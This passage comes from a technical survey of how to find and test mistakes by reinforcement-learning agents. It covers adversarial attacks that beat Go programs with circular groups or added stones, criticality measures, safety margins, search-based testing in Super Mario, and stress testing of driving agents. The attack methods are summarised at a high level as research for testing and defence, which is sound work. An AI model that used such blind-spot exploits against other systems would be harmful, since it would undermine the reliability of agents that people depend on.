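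The adversary's own network predicted the winner less confidently, and its estimates changed more slowly. It had trained on this kind of game, so a separate evaluator with similar experience might give an earlier warning. A human can often fill this role, since even amateurs can learn to recognize and avoid the trap.

An ensemble of Go programs might not help much. Without training against either program, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, which are also superhuman. These rates are low, so the programs would probably still disagree in some positions. But a human expert who had studied the adversary's games beat Leela Zero with the same strategy, and others have used it against ELF OpenGo and several more programs. An opponent that trained against an ensemble could search for positions that all its members misjudge.

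KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with circular groups. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang's team trained it further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the defended program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer.

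| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular positions in training, December 2023 | New attack without a circular group | 512 | 91% |
| Circular positions in training, December 2023 | Circular group | 4,096 | 65% |
| Circular positions in training, May 2024 | Circular group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
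| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Circular group | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, most clearly when the defender searched more, which cut one attacker's success rate from 81 to 4 per cent. But Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender. Most of the successful attacks still used circular groups, with small differences in size, position or the stones inside. Humans find these variants about equally easy to handle, whereas the programs had to learn them more or less separately.

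Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, since the convolutional design has been ruled out as the cause. A program that plays only against itself may rarely explore such positions. If so, a novelty detector might flag a circular group, but it would also have to flag the next variant. Their results don't show how often KataGo errs in ordinary games, because the attackers search for its worst positions. Many Go players had used KataGo since 2019 without anyone reporting this weakness.

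### Are these mistakes near a boundary in pixels?

A state far from a boundary in its features may still be near one in pixels, so a mistake there could still fit the view that mistakes gather near boundaries.

Go provides a version of this, with stones instead of pixels. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) describes attacks that add one or two stones in places where they affect neither the best move nor the outcome. With two such stones, the attacks succeeded over 90 per cent of the time against networks without search, and over 58 per cent of the time against programs that ran 50 simulations per move. (Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic, because the network's record of recent moves then implies that it has just played a poor move.)

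If those rates held for positions in general, nearly every position would be near a boundary. If 90 per cent of positions were near one and included every mistake, their error rate would be only 1.11 times the overall rate, and a tester who checked only those positions would save a tenth of the work. With 58 per cent, the ratio would be 1.7. The reply makes the hypothesis easier to defend but much less useful for finding mistakes.

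A small change that flips the agent's action may also be unrelated to the mistake. In CoinRun, moving the coin changes few pixels and can change the best action, so the agent's mistakes may well be near the indifference boundary in pixels. But the agent tends to keep running wherever the coin is, so a tester who moved the coin would often see no change of action. Some other small change might flip the action without revealing that the agent ignores coins. If the ambulance and the van produce identical input, no change to the input can separate them.

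The same is true of the circular groups in Go. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that are identical except for one stone, which completes the circle. That stone can decide whether KataGo misjudges the position, but a tester would need to know which of the many one-stone changes to try and how KataGo's evaluation should change.

Neither the CoinRun nor the Go experiments report whether mistakes are closer to a boundary in pixels or stones than correct decisions are.

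## Can the agent's own values and probabilities show which states matter most?

An agent that learns action values estimates what each action is worth in every state it meets. A program can use these estimates while the agent plays to calculate how much seems to depend on each choice, with very little computation and no oracle. Researchers call the result the state's importance or criticality, but they calculate it in at least five ways, and a state can rank near the top by one measure and near the bottom by another.

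### Five measures and a broken-down van

Suppose a car approaches a broken-down van. Passing on the left is worth 10, passing on the right is worth 9.9, and driving straight into the van is worth −50.

The action gap (the best action's value minus the second-best action's value) is 0.1, so the state is very close to an indifference boundary. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses this gap, which it credits to Huber and colleagues, as a baseline for choosing which moments of play to show people.

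Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare the best action with the worst one instead:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

This gives 60, so the same state is highly critical. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average over all actions from the best value:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

Here |A| is the number of actions. The average is about −10, so the result is about 20. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2020) weights every action equally and takes the variance of the values, which is 799.

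The fifth measure is the entropy of the policy, which uses the agent's probabilities:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

An agent that always takes the best action has zero entropy in every state. If it picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, it passes the van on the left 52 per cent of the time and on the right 48 per cent, and almost never hits it, so its entropy is 0.69. The table compares this state with one where only the left side is free and one where there is no van.

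| Measure | Both sides free (10, 9.9, −50) | Only the left free (10, −50, −50) | No van (10, 9.9, 9.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus second-best | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 |
| Best minus worst | 60 | 60 | 0.2 |
| Best minus average | 20 | 40 | 0.1 |
| Variance | 799 | 800 | 0.007 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.00 | 1.10 |

The first state is both near an indifference boundary and highly critical. The best action's value minus the second-best's is the loss from the smallest possible mistake, best minus worst is the loss from the largest, and best minus average is the expected loss from choosing at random. Which of these matters depends on the mistakes the agent is likely to make. If it has noticed the van, it will choose only between left and right and lose at most 0.1. If it hasn't, it could lose 60, which the gap between the top two values doesn't show.

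The first two states have almost the same variance, although a random choice hits something a third of the time in the first and two thirds of the time in the second. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) argues against using variance with a more extreme example, in which one of 21 actions earns 100 and the rest earn −100. Replacing the best action with a random one lowers the reward by about 190 on average, and the variance is 1,814. If the rewards are instead spread evenly from −100 to 100, the average loss falls to 100, but the variance roughly doubles to 3,667.

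Karino and colleagues have a different reason for choosing variance. They define a state's importance as the amount by which the uncertainty about the return shrinks once the action is known:

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] - \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}[R \mid a]\big] = \mathrm{Var}_a\big[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

This measures how much the choice of action determines the result, but not how much harm a mistake would do.

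### What the high-stakes states look like

Amir and Amir developed their measure to show people what an agent can do without making them watch hours of play. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes the procedure, in which the agent plays in a simulator while a program keeps a short list of the most important states so far. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one on the list, the program replaces the old state with the new one and saves the moments just before and after it. Because the most important states often look alike, a second version compares each new state with the most similar one on the list and keeps whichever is more important.

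Participants in Amir and Amir's study judged agents' abilities better from these clips than from other kinds of summary, and the more varied version improved their judgments further. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the participants compared three *Pacman* agents with different amounts of training. That paper describes the selected clips as representative of an agent's best performance, and adds other measures to also show the agent's limitations.

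*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a similar problem in a small version of *Pacman*. When the task was to eat, the best-minus-worst measure picked out positions right next to the food. Moving away from the food there would be a bad mistake, but a player hardly needs guidance in those positions.

Karino and colleagues used their measure to speed up training. Their test maze has 121 cells, with a cliff along the middle column except for one safe cell in the centre. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling. After training, the safe cell was the most important state by their measure, as expected. During training, the agent took the action it believed was best 95 per cent of the time in the most important tenth of states, and explored more elsewhere. It needed a median of 6,450 steps to learn the shortest path, compared with 22,815 for an agent that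 explored in the usual way, with 100 runs of each.

In the video game *Breakout*, the critical states were those in which the agent had to move its paddle towards the falling ball. Once the paddle was certain to reach the ball, the state was no longer critical, and the agent could explore where to hit it.

### Does low or high entropy mark a critical state?

Huang and colleagues call a state critical if the policy's entropy is below a threshold. They reason that an agent should strongly favour one action only where the choice matters. On an empty motorway, a driving agent can speed up or slow down a little without consequence, but if the car in front brakes hard, it has to brake too.

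This works only if the agent is actually indifferent when little depends on its choice. Ordinary training gives it no reason to be, and may produce a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, so that every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore use maximum-entropy training, which adds a bonus to the reward at each step:

$$r_t + \alpha\,H(s_t)$$

The agent then earns a bonus for acting randomly, and gives it up only where a particular action earns more. Even so, the researchers found that the gap between the best action's value and the average action's value was more reliable than entropy. An agent may collect the bonus in ways unrelated to how much its choice of action matters. For instance, if the environment caps steering commands, the agent can vary its commands beyond the cap without changing where the car goes.

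Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, still follow the low-entropy convention, favouring low-entropy states as the places where an alternative trajectory should branch off.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, take high entropy as the sign of a critical state. They train language models that answer questions by searching the web and reading pages over several steps. Their definition of criticality is the standard deviation of the final reward when the agent draws its next action afresh from its own policy and then continues with its most likely choices:

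$$C(s) = \mathrm{std}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(s,a)\big]$$

They estimated this for 294 states from 70 questions. In more than half of the states, drawing a new action made almost no difference to the reward. In about a tenth, the standard deviation exceeded 0.4. The high-criticality states had higher entropy (p = 0.002). Cliff's delta was 0.42, which means that a randomly chosen high-criticality state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen low-criticality state about 71 per cent of the time, ignoring ties.

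Part of this relationship follows from the definition. If the agent always takes the same action in a state, sampling another action changes nothing, so both the criticality and the entropy are zero. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the agent picks an action that leads to a right answer with probability *p*. The standard deviation of the reward is then $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when *p* is 50 per cent but about 0.1 when *p* is 99 or 1 per cent. A state in which the agent almost always fails therefore has the same low criticality as one in which it almost always succeeds.

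Huang and colleagues look for states where a careless action would have bad consequences, even if this agent would never take it. Shen and colleagues look for states where the agent varies between actions and its choice affects the result, because training can improve its choice there. When only the left side of the van is free, the state is highly critical by Huang and colleagues' measure, but its criticality is almost zero by Shen and colleagues' measure because the agent passes on the left every time.

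High entropy doesn't guarantee that the choice of action matters either. Entropy is highest on the road without a van, where all three actions are about equally good. For a language model, an action is a piece of text, so the same search request worded in two ways counts as two actions. The model may therefore have high entropy even when nearly all its likely outputs request the same search.

Entropy does seem to help with training, though. The standard method, GRPO, gives every step in a run the same credit. CARL tries out several actions in high-entropy states and trains only on those actions. With a model of 4 billion parameters and at most ten actions per question, CARL raised the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 57.0 to 58.4. It trained on 32 actions per question instead of 81. When Shen and colleagues chose the states at random, the score fell to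 56.2. The high-entropy states were therefore better to train on than random ones, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the agent's wrong decisions were in those states.

### How many random actions can the agent afford?

None of the five measures tells a supervisor how much reward is really at risk, because all of them rely on the agent's own numbers. Grushin and colleagues try to check such numbers against what happens when the agent acts badly. They define the "true criticality" of a moment as the reward that the agent can expect to lose if it takes *n* random actions in a row and then returns to its policy:

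$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R]$$

Here π′ is the policy with *n* random actions starting at time *t*. Each random action may be the one the agent would have chosen anyway. If *n* is 1 and the agent's own choice is the best, this is the best-minus-average measure calculated from true values.

To estimate it, a simulator runs the game up to time *t* and saves the state. The agent plays on normally and the program adds up its discounted reward. The program then returns to the saved state, makes the agent take *n* random actions, lets it play on and adds up the reward again. The program repeats this at least ten times, until the average is precise enough, and takes the difference between the rewards with and without the random actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, each run can stop after 459 steps, since later rewards have less than 1 per cent of their original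 weight.

This is much too slow to do during play, so Grushin and colleagues looked for a "proxy criticality", a number that is quick to calculate and tends to rise with true criticality. They subtracted the worst action's score from the best action's score. The scores were the action values for agents trained with APE-X, which learns those values, and the logarithms of the action probabilities for agents trained with A3C, which learns a policy directly.

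To link the two quantities, they ran 1,000 games for each agent and measured both at one moment in each game, with *n* set to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They chose half of the moments at random and the other half to cover the whole range of proxy values, because high values are rare. For each proxy value and each *n*, they estimated a level of true criticality that 95 per cent of cases stay below.

The safety margin introduced earlier follows from these levels and a tolerance that the user sets. It is the largest tested *n* for which the 95 per cent level is within the tolerance at that *n* and at every smaller tested *n*. Suppose the levels at the current proxy value are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.6, 3 and 5. With a tolerance of 1, the margin is 4 random actions, because the level is 0.9 at *n* = 4 and 1.6 at *n* = 8, the next value tested. The real margin might be as high as 7. With a tolerance of 0.1,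 the margin is zero.

On 200 moments reserved for testing, the levels held in 93 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the game, the agent and *n*. A weak proxy makes such a margin overcautious, but still valid. If a low proxy value sometimes occurs with high true criticality, the 95 per cent level rises and the margin shrinks for every moment with that proxy value.

Grushin and colleagues then tested whether margins shrink before an agent fails. They ran two agents of intermediate skill for 100 episodes each of *Beamrider*, a shooting game, and looked at the steps just before the agent died.

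| Agent and tolerance | 1 step before death | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| A3C, 1.0 | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |
| APE-X, 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| APE-X, 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |

For the A3C agent, the proxy value one step before death was in the top 5 per cent of all values in 47 per cent of cases. If the proxy were unrelated to death, this would happen in 5 per cent of cases. A high proxy value means a small safety margin, so Grushin and colleagues report that 47 per cent of losses fall in the lowest 5 per cent of safety margins. They conclude that supervising 5 per cent of decisions could prevent roughly half of the agent's errors.

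The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. It did not test whether intervening could still save the agent, and one step before death may be too late. The APE-X agent's figure was 22 per cent, less than half as high, and four steps before death its margins were about the same as in the rest of the game. Supervising 5 per cent of the steps in a 2,000-step episode would also mean 100 interruptions, most of them at harmless moments.

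The losses were deaths, and an earlier decision may have caused them. Grushin and colleagues didn't check whether the agent's last action was wrong. Their 95 per cent levels may also be unreliable just before these deaths, because the samples used to estimate them left out the last 32 steps of every game and the highest 5 per cent of proxy values.

Grushin and colleagues had no comparable test for their other game, *Pong*, because the agents there rarely lost a point. The sampling for both games and both agents took about a week on one desktop computer and required a simulator that can return to a saved state. For a robot or a car, the margins would have to come from a simulation, and the researchers leave open how well those margins would transfer to the real world.

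Another problem is that the definition of true criticality assumes the agent's own action is good. In the amber-light example with cross traffic, the agent that switches at 22 metres wrongly goes at 21 metres and loses 10.1 compared with stopping. A random choice would stop half the time and lose only 5.05 on average, so the true criticality is −5.05. At 23 metres the agent correctly stops, and the true criticality is 5.15. A supervisor who watched only when true criticality was high would therefore watch at 23 metres but not at 21, where the agent makes the mistake that leads to the crash.

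Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the proxy to be high anyway, because the agent has learned from similar situations where the choice usually mattered. The *Beamrider* result fits that explanation. But then the proxy serves as a warning in states where it does not match the quantity it is meant to estimate.

### Replacing the agent's decisions

Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) measure the importance of decisions without using the agent's values or probabilities. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, they replace some of the agent's decisions with a simple default, usually repeating the previous action, and see whether the agent still succeeds.

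They borrow the method from software testing. To find a bug, engineers run a program on many inputs and record which lines of code it executes each time. A line is suspicious if the program executes it often in failed runs and seldom in successful ones. One of the usual scores, called Ochiai, is

$$\frac{F_1}{\sqrt{(F_1 + F_0)(F_1 + S_1)}}$$

where $F_1$ and $S_1$ are the numbers of failed and successful runs that executed the line, and $F_0$ is the number of failed runs that did not.

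For an agent, the default action can serve as the suspicious line. (Pouget and colleagues label the counts the other way round, but this reading fits their stated aim.) Each time the agent reaches a new state during a run, the program randomly selects whether to use the default action there and keeps that setting for the rest of the run. A run succeeds if its reward exceeds a threshold, which is set so that about half the runs succeed.

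Suppose 100 runs pass through a state. The program uses the default in 40 of them, and 36 of those fail. It keeps the agent's decision in the other 60, and 14 of those fail. The score is 36/√(50 × 40), or 0.80. If half of each group had failed instead, the default would have made no difference and the score would be 20/√(50 × 40), or 0.45.

The ranking needs checking, but in large environments nobody knows the right order. Pouget and colleagues therefore test it with "pruned" policies, which keep the agent's decisions in the highest-ranked states and use the default everywhere else. If the ranking is good, keeping the agent's decisions in a few states should recover most of the reward. The table shows how much of the original policy was needed to recover 90 per cent of the reward.

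| Environment | States kept, ranked | States kept, random order | Steps decided by the agent, ranked | Steps decided by the agent, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the default could make more than three-quarters of the decisions, and the important states were those where the pole was close to falling. In *Space Invaders*, the agent had to make 93 per cent of the decisions, because the important states were also the ones it visited most.

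The comparison makes the ranking look somewhat better than it is, because Pouget and colleagues combined four scoring formulas and took the best result at each point. In 6 of the 23 Atari games, the pruned policies never regained 90 per cent of the reward. The researchers had to merge similar screens into one state to keep the number of states manageable, and their runs still missed many states.

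The choice of default also affects which states count as important. If the default in CartPole were to push right, states with the pole leaning left would look more important than their mirror images, because pushing right would make the pole fall. In most games, using random actions as the default gave similar or slightly worse results.

*Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) simplifies the method by comparing the expected reward after the agent's chosen action with the average after a random one. This is close to true criticality with a single random action. In 20 small mazes with lava, the resulting pruned policies did about as well overall as those from the software-testing method.

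*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs neither the agent's values nor control over its actions. One network is trained to predict an episode's return from video, and a second to select as few frames as possible while still allowing the first to predict the return. But a frame can help predict the return without showing the decision that caused it. In a driving task, a frame of a wrecked car predicts a low return even though the driver's mistake came earlier.

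### High stakes and likely mistakes

Expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause, and most of these measures estimate only the size of that loss. A state can therefore rank high even if the agent rarely makes mistakes there. Pouget and colleagues compared a good and a bad CartPole policy, using their method's ranking of states for the good one. In the top 10 per cent of states, the two policies chose the same action 80 per cent of the time, and they differed mostly in lower-ranked states. Starting at the top of the list would therefore reveal few of the bad policy's mistakes. Pouget and colleagues suggest that agents first learn to act well in the states that matter most. This evidence is limited to one comparison in a simple game with two actions, where two policies choosing at random would agree half the time.

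High entropy and a small gap between the top two actions track the chance of a mistake more closely, because they show where the agent has no clear preference between actions. They can't reveal confident mistakes like those of Gemma-4-31B.

All measures that use the agent's values or probabilities also fail if those numbers are wrong. Suppose the driving agent doesn't recognize the van and estimates that driving on is worth 9.8 instead of −50. Its estimates are then 10, 9.9 and 9.8, as on the empty road, so best minus worst falls from 60 to 0.2 and the state looks unimportant. Conversely, an empty road would look critical if the agent wrongly expected a collision there.

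Grushin and colleagues' A3C agent averaged more than 20 of the 21 possible points in *Pong*, yet its proxy values still understated the importance of some situations. The scale of learned values can also differ between agents, since methods such as advantage learning widen the gaps between action values, so a threshold that suits one agent may be useless for another.

Huang and colleagues show an agent's critical states to a person, who may then spot where the agent misjudges the stakes. If a self-driving car doesn't treat red lights as critical, or always stops at empty crossings, a passenger may notice and refuse to ride in it. The researchers tested this with 72 people and *Pong*, using sets of critical states they had assembled by hand. Seeing the agent take a wrong action in a critical state significantly lowered people's trust, but a missing or superfluous critical state had no significant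 effect. Even after seeing only correct examples, almost half of the participants said they would take control in a similar state, although the agent didn't need help there.

Replacing the agent's actions in a simulator avoids wrong estimates, because the rewards come from the environment. It can also expose some mistakes directly, since a negative true criticality, like the −5.05 at 21 metres, means that the agent's action is worse than a random one. A ranking by importance puts such states at the bottom, so a tester looking for mistakes should check that end of the list as well. However, a negative value exposes only bad mistakes. If the agent passes the van on the right instead of the left, its choice is worse by 0.1 but still about 20 better than a random one, so the criticality stays positive.

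## How are agents tested in states where one wrong action can lead to failure?

An importance ranking estimates how harmful a mistake would be in each state. To learn whether the agent makes that mistake, a tester can put the agent in the state and watch what it does. The tester first has to find high-risk states and then get the agent into them, since a competent agent may rarely reach them by itself.

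### Searching for boundary states

The method in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* needs only a simulator. It starts with a depth-first search for a run that completes the task. The search tries an action, moves to the resulting state and repeats. When it reaches an unsafe state, it backtracks to the previous state and tries another action. If every action it tries from a state leads to failure, it backtracks past that state too. The first run to reach the goal becomes the reference run.

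Suppose Mario is running towards a pit and has to jump by step 57 to clear it. The search keeps him running until he falls into the pit at step 60, then backtracks through steps 59 and 58, where it is too late to jump. Jumping at step 57 succeeds. The search records step 57 as a boundary state because it lies on the reference run and one of the actions available there leads to a state that the search had to abandon.

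If the game is partly random, the search has to try each action several times to see what it can do. The chance that *n* tries all miss an outcome of probability *p* is $(1-p)^n$. To see the outcome with confidence *c*, the search therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.9, this gives 21.9, so 22 tries are enough, with a 0.9²², or 9.8 per cent, chance of missing the outcome. An outcome of probability 0.01 would take 230 tries. The 90 per cent applies to a single outcome of a single action. If there are ten such outcomes in different places, the chance of seeing all of them is about 35 per cent.

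Some of the recorded states may not be true boundary states. In the Mario experiments, the search used only two moves, running fast to the right and jumping to the right. Mario might have escaped from some of the abandoned states by running left, a move available to one of the tested agents.

The formal definition is also very broad, since it includes any state where some action has any chance of leading to a bad state. If every action on an icy road carries a 1 per cent risk of a fatal skid, every state on that road is a boundary state, even though the agent's choice does not affect the risk.

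### What the Super Mario tests found

In each test, a program replays the actions of the reference run up to a chosen point and then hands control to the agent. The agent fails the test if it reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps.

Tappler and colleagues built three test suites. In the simple suite, the agent takes control exactly at each boundary state. In the interval suite, it also takes control a few steps earlier and a few steps later, always on the reference run so that no test starts in a bad state. The action-coverage suite goes back *k* steps from the boundary state and forces every possible sequence of *k* actions before the agent takes over. With four actions and *k* = 2, that makes 16 tests for each boundary state. A test is invalid if the forced actions alone consistently end the game.

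The researchers tested three agents that had trained for 80,000 episodes on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* They ran each test for 40 steps and repeated it 10 times. The agent with the largest set of actions failed about 38 per cent of the simple tests, while the agent with only two actions failed 10 per cent. Every agent failed tests in every suite. At the third and fourth boundary states, the interval suite exposed failures that the simple suite had missed in the agent with the most actions.

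Ten repetitions are few for a game with random outcomes. If an agent fails from some state 10 per cent of the time, ten repetitions will show no failures in 35 per cent of cases. In a further experiment, the simple suite found failures at one boundary state, while a larger suite containing the same test found none.

The high failure rates don't show that failures concentrate at boundary states, because the researchers ran no matched tests elsewhere. They did start the agents from many other places, using randomly altered versions of the reference run's action sequence, but for those tests they report the agents' rewards, not how often the agents died. A fair comparison would also need starting points that are equally far from the next hazard, because an agent that starts in a safe place may still reach a hazard within a 40-step test.

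Even a matched comparison of failures would not show whether wrong decisions are more common at the boundary. Suppose an agent chooses wrongly 5 per cent of the time in every state. It would fail 5 per cent of the time at the boundary, where a single error is fatal, but only 0.0125 per cent of the time where failure takes three errors in a row. Failures would be 400 times as common at the boundary, even though the error rate is the same everywhere.

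The results suggest that an agent's familiarity with a state affects how often it fails there. The agent with the most actions failed least at the early boundary states, which it had explored most in training. Higher average reward was loosely associated with fewer failures across all agents, stages of training and suites (correlation −0.7). But among agents trained for only 20,000 episodes, the safest one earned the lowest reward.

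### Testing the most important decisions first

Passing a test does not guarantee that an agent will act safely in untested states. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) address this in *Test Where Decisions Matter* with a method that can prove an agent safe after testing only some of its decisions. The method requires a complete model of the environment, including the probability of every outcome of every action, and an agent that always takes the same action in a given state.

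From the model, a program calculates two numbers for each state. The optimistic estimate is the probability of staying safe if the agent makes the best possible choice wherever nobody has tested it yet. The pessimistic estimate assumes the worst possible choices instead. A state's importance is the largest difference that one action can make to the optimistic estimate:

$$\text{rank}(s) = \max_{a,a'}\left[e_{\text{opt}}(s,a) - e_{\text{opt}}(s,a')\right]$$

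This resembles the best-minus-worst measure, but it uses the model's probability of safety instead of the agent's own values. On the icy road where every action is equally risky, the importance is zero.

The program checks which action the agent chooses in each of the most important states, removes the other actions in those states from the model, and repeats its calculations. If the pessimistic estimate for a state meets the user's required safety level, the agent is safe when it starts from that state, whatever it does in the untested states. If the optimistic estimate is below that level, the agent is unsafe when it starts from that state.

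Suppose a driving agent comes to a fork. The left road is safe, and the right road leads to the amber light at 21 metres, with cross traffic. At first, the light has an importance of 1, since stopping is safe and going means a crash. The fork has an importance of 0, because either road is safe if the agent chooses well afterwards. The program checks what the agent does at the light, and the agent goes. The program then removes stopping from the model, so the right road now leads to a certain crash and the importance of the fork rises to 1. The program checks the fork next. If the agent turns left, it is safe when it starts from the fork, even though its decision at the light is wrong.

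The order of testing therefore adapts to the mistakes found so far. Pranger and colleagues describe the unsafe region as growing outwards from a hazard until it contains every state from which the agent's policy is unsafe. They also prove that the procedure ends, because the two estimates are equal once the agent's action in every state is known.

For large problems, the method groups similar states and tests only a fraction of each group. If all the tested states are safe, it marks the whole group as safe, so it can miss a mistake in an untested state. Its proofs also hold only for the model of the environment. If the model leaves out ice, the method can certify an agent that would skid on it as safe.

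### When the model comes from recorded runs

In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) build a simplified model of the environment from recorded runs of the agent, since most environments have no complete model. They group similar states into nodes and draw arrows between them, labelled with how often the agent moved from one to the other. A separate network, the risk critic, estimates the future safety cost from each state, and nodes with a high estimate count as unsafe. Storm, a model checker, then calculates the probability that the agent reaches its goal without passing through an unsafe node. If this probability is lower than required, Storm returns a path on which the agent fails to do this.

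If Storm finds nothing, the agent may still be unsafe, because the recorded runs may have missed the dangerous situations. A second stage therefore selects the states with the highest estimated risk and runs the agent from them. An ensemble of five networks checks whether each state resembles the recorded data. If it does, the program alters the state in the direction that makes the agent's value estimates less consistent with one another, to try to reach states less like the recorded ones.

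The researchers tried this on two navigation tasks and a simulation of insulin dosing, limiting the search to 100 episodes. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each task. The search reported 94 in the maze and 86 in the other navigation task, more than either of two competing methods did. In the dosing task, the competing method DRLFuzz reported the most violations, 100, but they were much closer to the recorded data.

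These counts may not reflect actual failures, because the published algorithm reports a violation as soon as the risk critic's estimate passes a threshold, whether or not the agent goes on to fail. The search also starts from states where estimated risk is already high, so it is less impressive that it found a violation in its first run in every task. To show that these states are dangerous, researchers would need to let the agent continue and count actual collisions or dangerous glucose levels. Comparing these results with runs from low-risk states would show whether the ranking helps.

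The simplified model is also only a rough copy of the agent. The action assigned to a node matched the agent's in over 83 per cent of nodes in one navigation task, but in only 51 per cent in the maze and 37 per cent in the dosing task, so a dangerous path through the graph may be one that the agent would never take. Le and colleagues prove that their two stages together have only a small probability of missing a violation, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the risk critic's error stays within a fixed limit for every state and action. Training a neural network does not guarantee this.

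### Steering the traffic towards a crash

A tester can control the agent's surroundings and try to drive it into a dangerous state, rather than placing it there directly. Adaptive stress testing treats this as a separate learning problem. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) uses a version of this method to test an agent that drives on a simulated three-lane motorway with 40 vehicles. A search program chooses the actions of the eight vehicles nearest to the agent. Each can change lanes in either direction, accelerate, brake or do nothing, so there are 390,625 possible combinations at every step.

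The search program needs a reward that leads it towards collisions. The standard reward favours likely behaviour by the other cars, so that the search finds the most probable failures. This reward is difficult to define when the cars choose from a short list of manoeuvres and react to one another, because nobody knows how probable each combination is. Du and Driggs-Campbell therefore compared three substitutes. One used the distance to the car ahead. Another rewarded states where the tested agent's best action value was far above its average action value, a difference they sometimes call "variance". The third used a network trained on people's labels of which situations are dangerous.

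The resulting crashes were judged by the share of time steps in which a published set of rules for safe driving was broken. The value-based reward increased this share only slightly compared with the distance reward. In one of two starting situations, the reward based on human labels raised the median share from 21 to 32 per cent.

Action values were a poor guide to which states are critical. Suppose the agent follows another car at a safe distance, with cars on both sides. Keeping its speed is worth 10, and the other four actions all end in collisions worth −50. The measure, which is the best action's value minus the average, is 48, so the state looks highly critical even though the agent is safe if it holds its course. Once a crash is unavoidable, all five actions are worth −50 and the measure is zero. A search for states with high scores will therefore favor tight but orderly traffic and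 give no weight to the last seconds before a crash.

The human labels had another advantage over the value-based measure, which doesn't take the agent's chosen action into account. The network trained on these labels received that action along with the positions and speeds of nearby cars, so it could distinguish careful from reckless driving in the same traffic. When the network's prediction was uncertain, the reward relied more on the distance to the car ahead.

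The experiment compares how dangerous the driving was within runs that ended in a crash. It does not show that human labels find more failures. The comparison suits a reward for danger, but a tester looking for isolated wrong decisions in otherwise calm traffic might prefer a different reward.

### When does a failed run become lost?

To work out where a failed run went wrong, Chen and colleagues look for the step at which the robot crosses the failure boundary, where recoverability (the same policy's chance of still succeeding) drops below one half. When recoverability is near one half, an estimate from 16 restarts of the simulator has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and one from 32 restarts has a standard error of about 9, so the exact step is uncertain.

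Restarting a simulator so often is slow, so Chen and colleagues looked for a training signal that was faster to compute. They divided each task by hand into stages, such as reaching a block, grasping it, carrying it and placing it on a coaster. They then attributed each failure to the furthest stage that the robot had entered but not completed. This matched the stage in which the run crossed the failure boundary in 78.1 per cent of cases, whereas always choosing the most common stage would have been right in 52.1 per cent. The estimate's median distance from the measured crossing was 19 steps, or about two seconds. An engineer could use it to identify the grasp as the problem, but not to pick out one bad movement.

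Chen and colleagues used the signal to retrain the policies, aiming to correct the stage where each run broke down. One policy's success rate with real robots rose from 57 to 84 per cent under familiar conditions, and from 41 to 72 per cent with different lighting, backgrounds and object positions. In the simulator, failed runs crossed the boundary 31 steps later than before. The chance of success rose by 21.3 percentage points in states near the boundary, but by only 3.8 points in states well past it.

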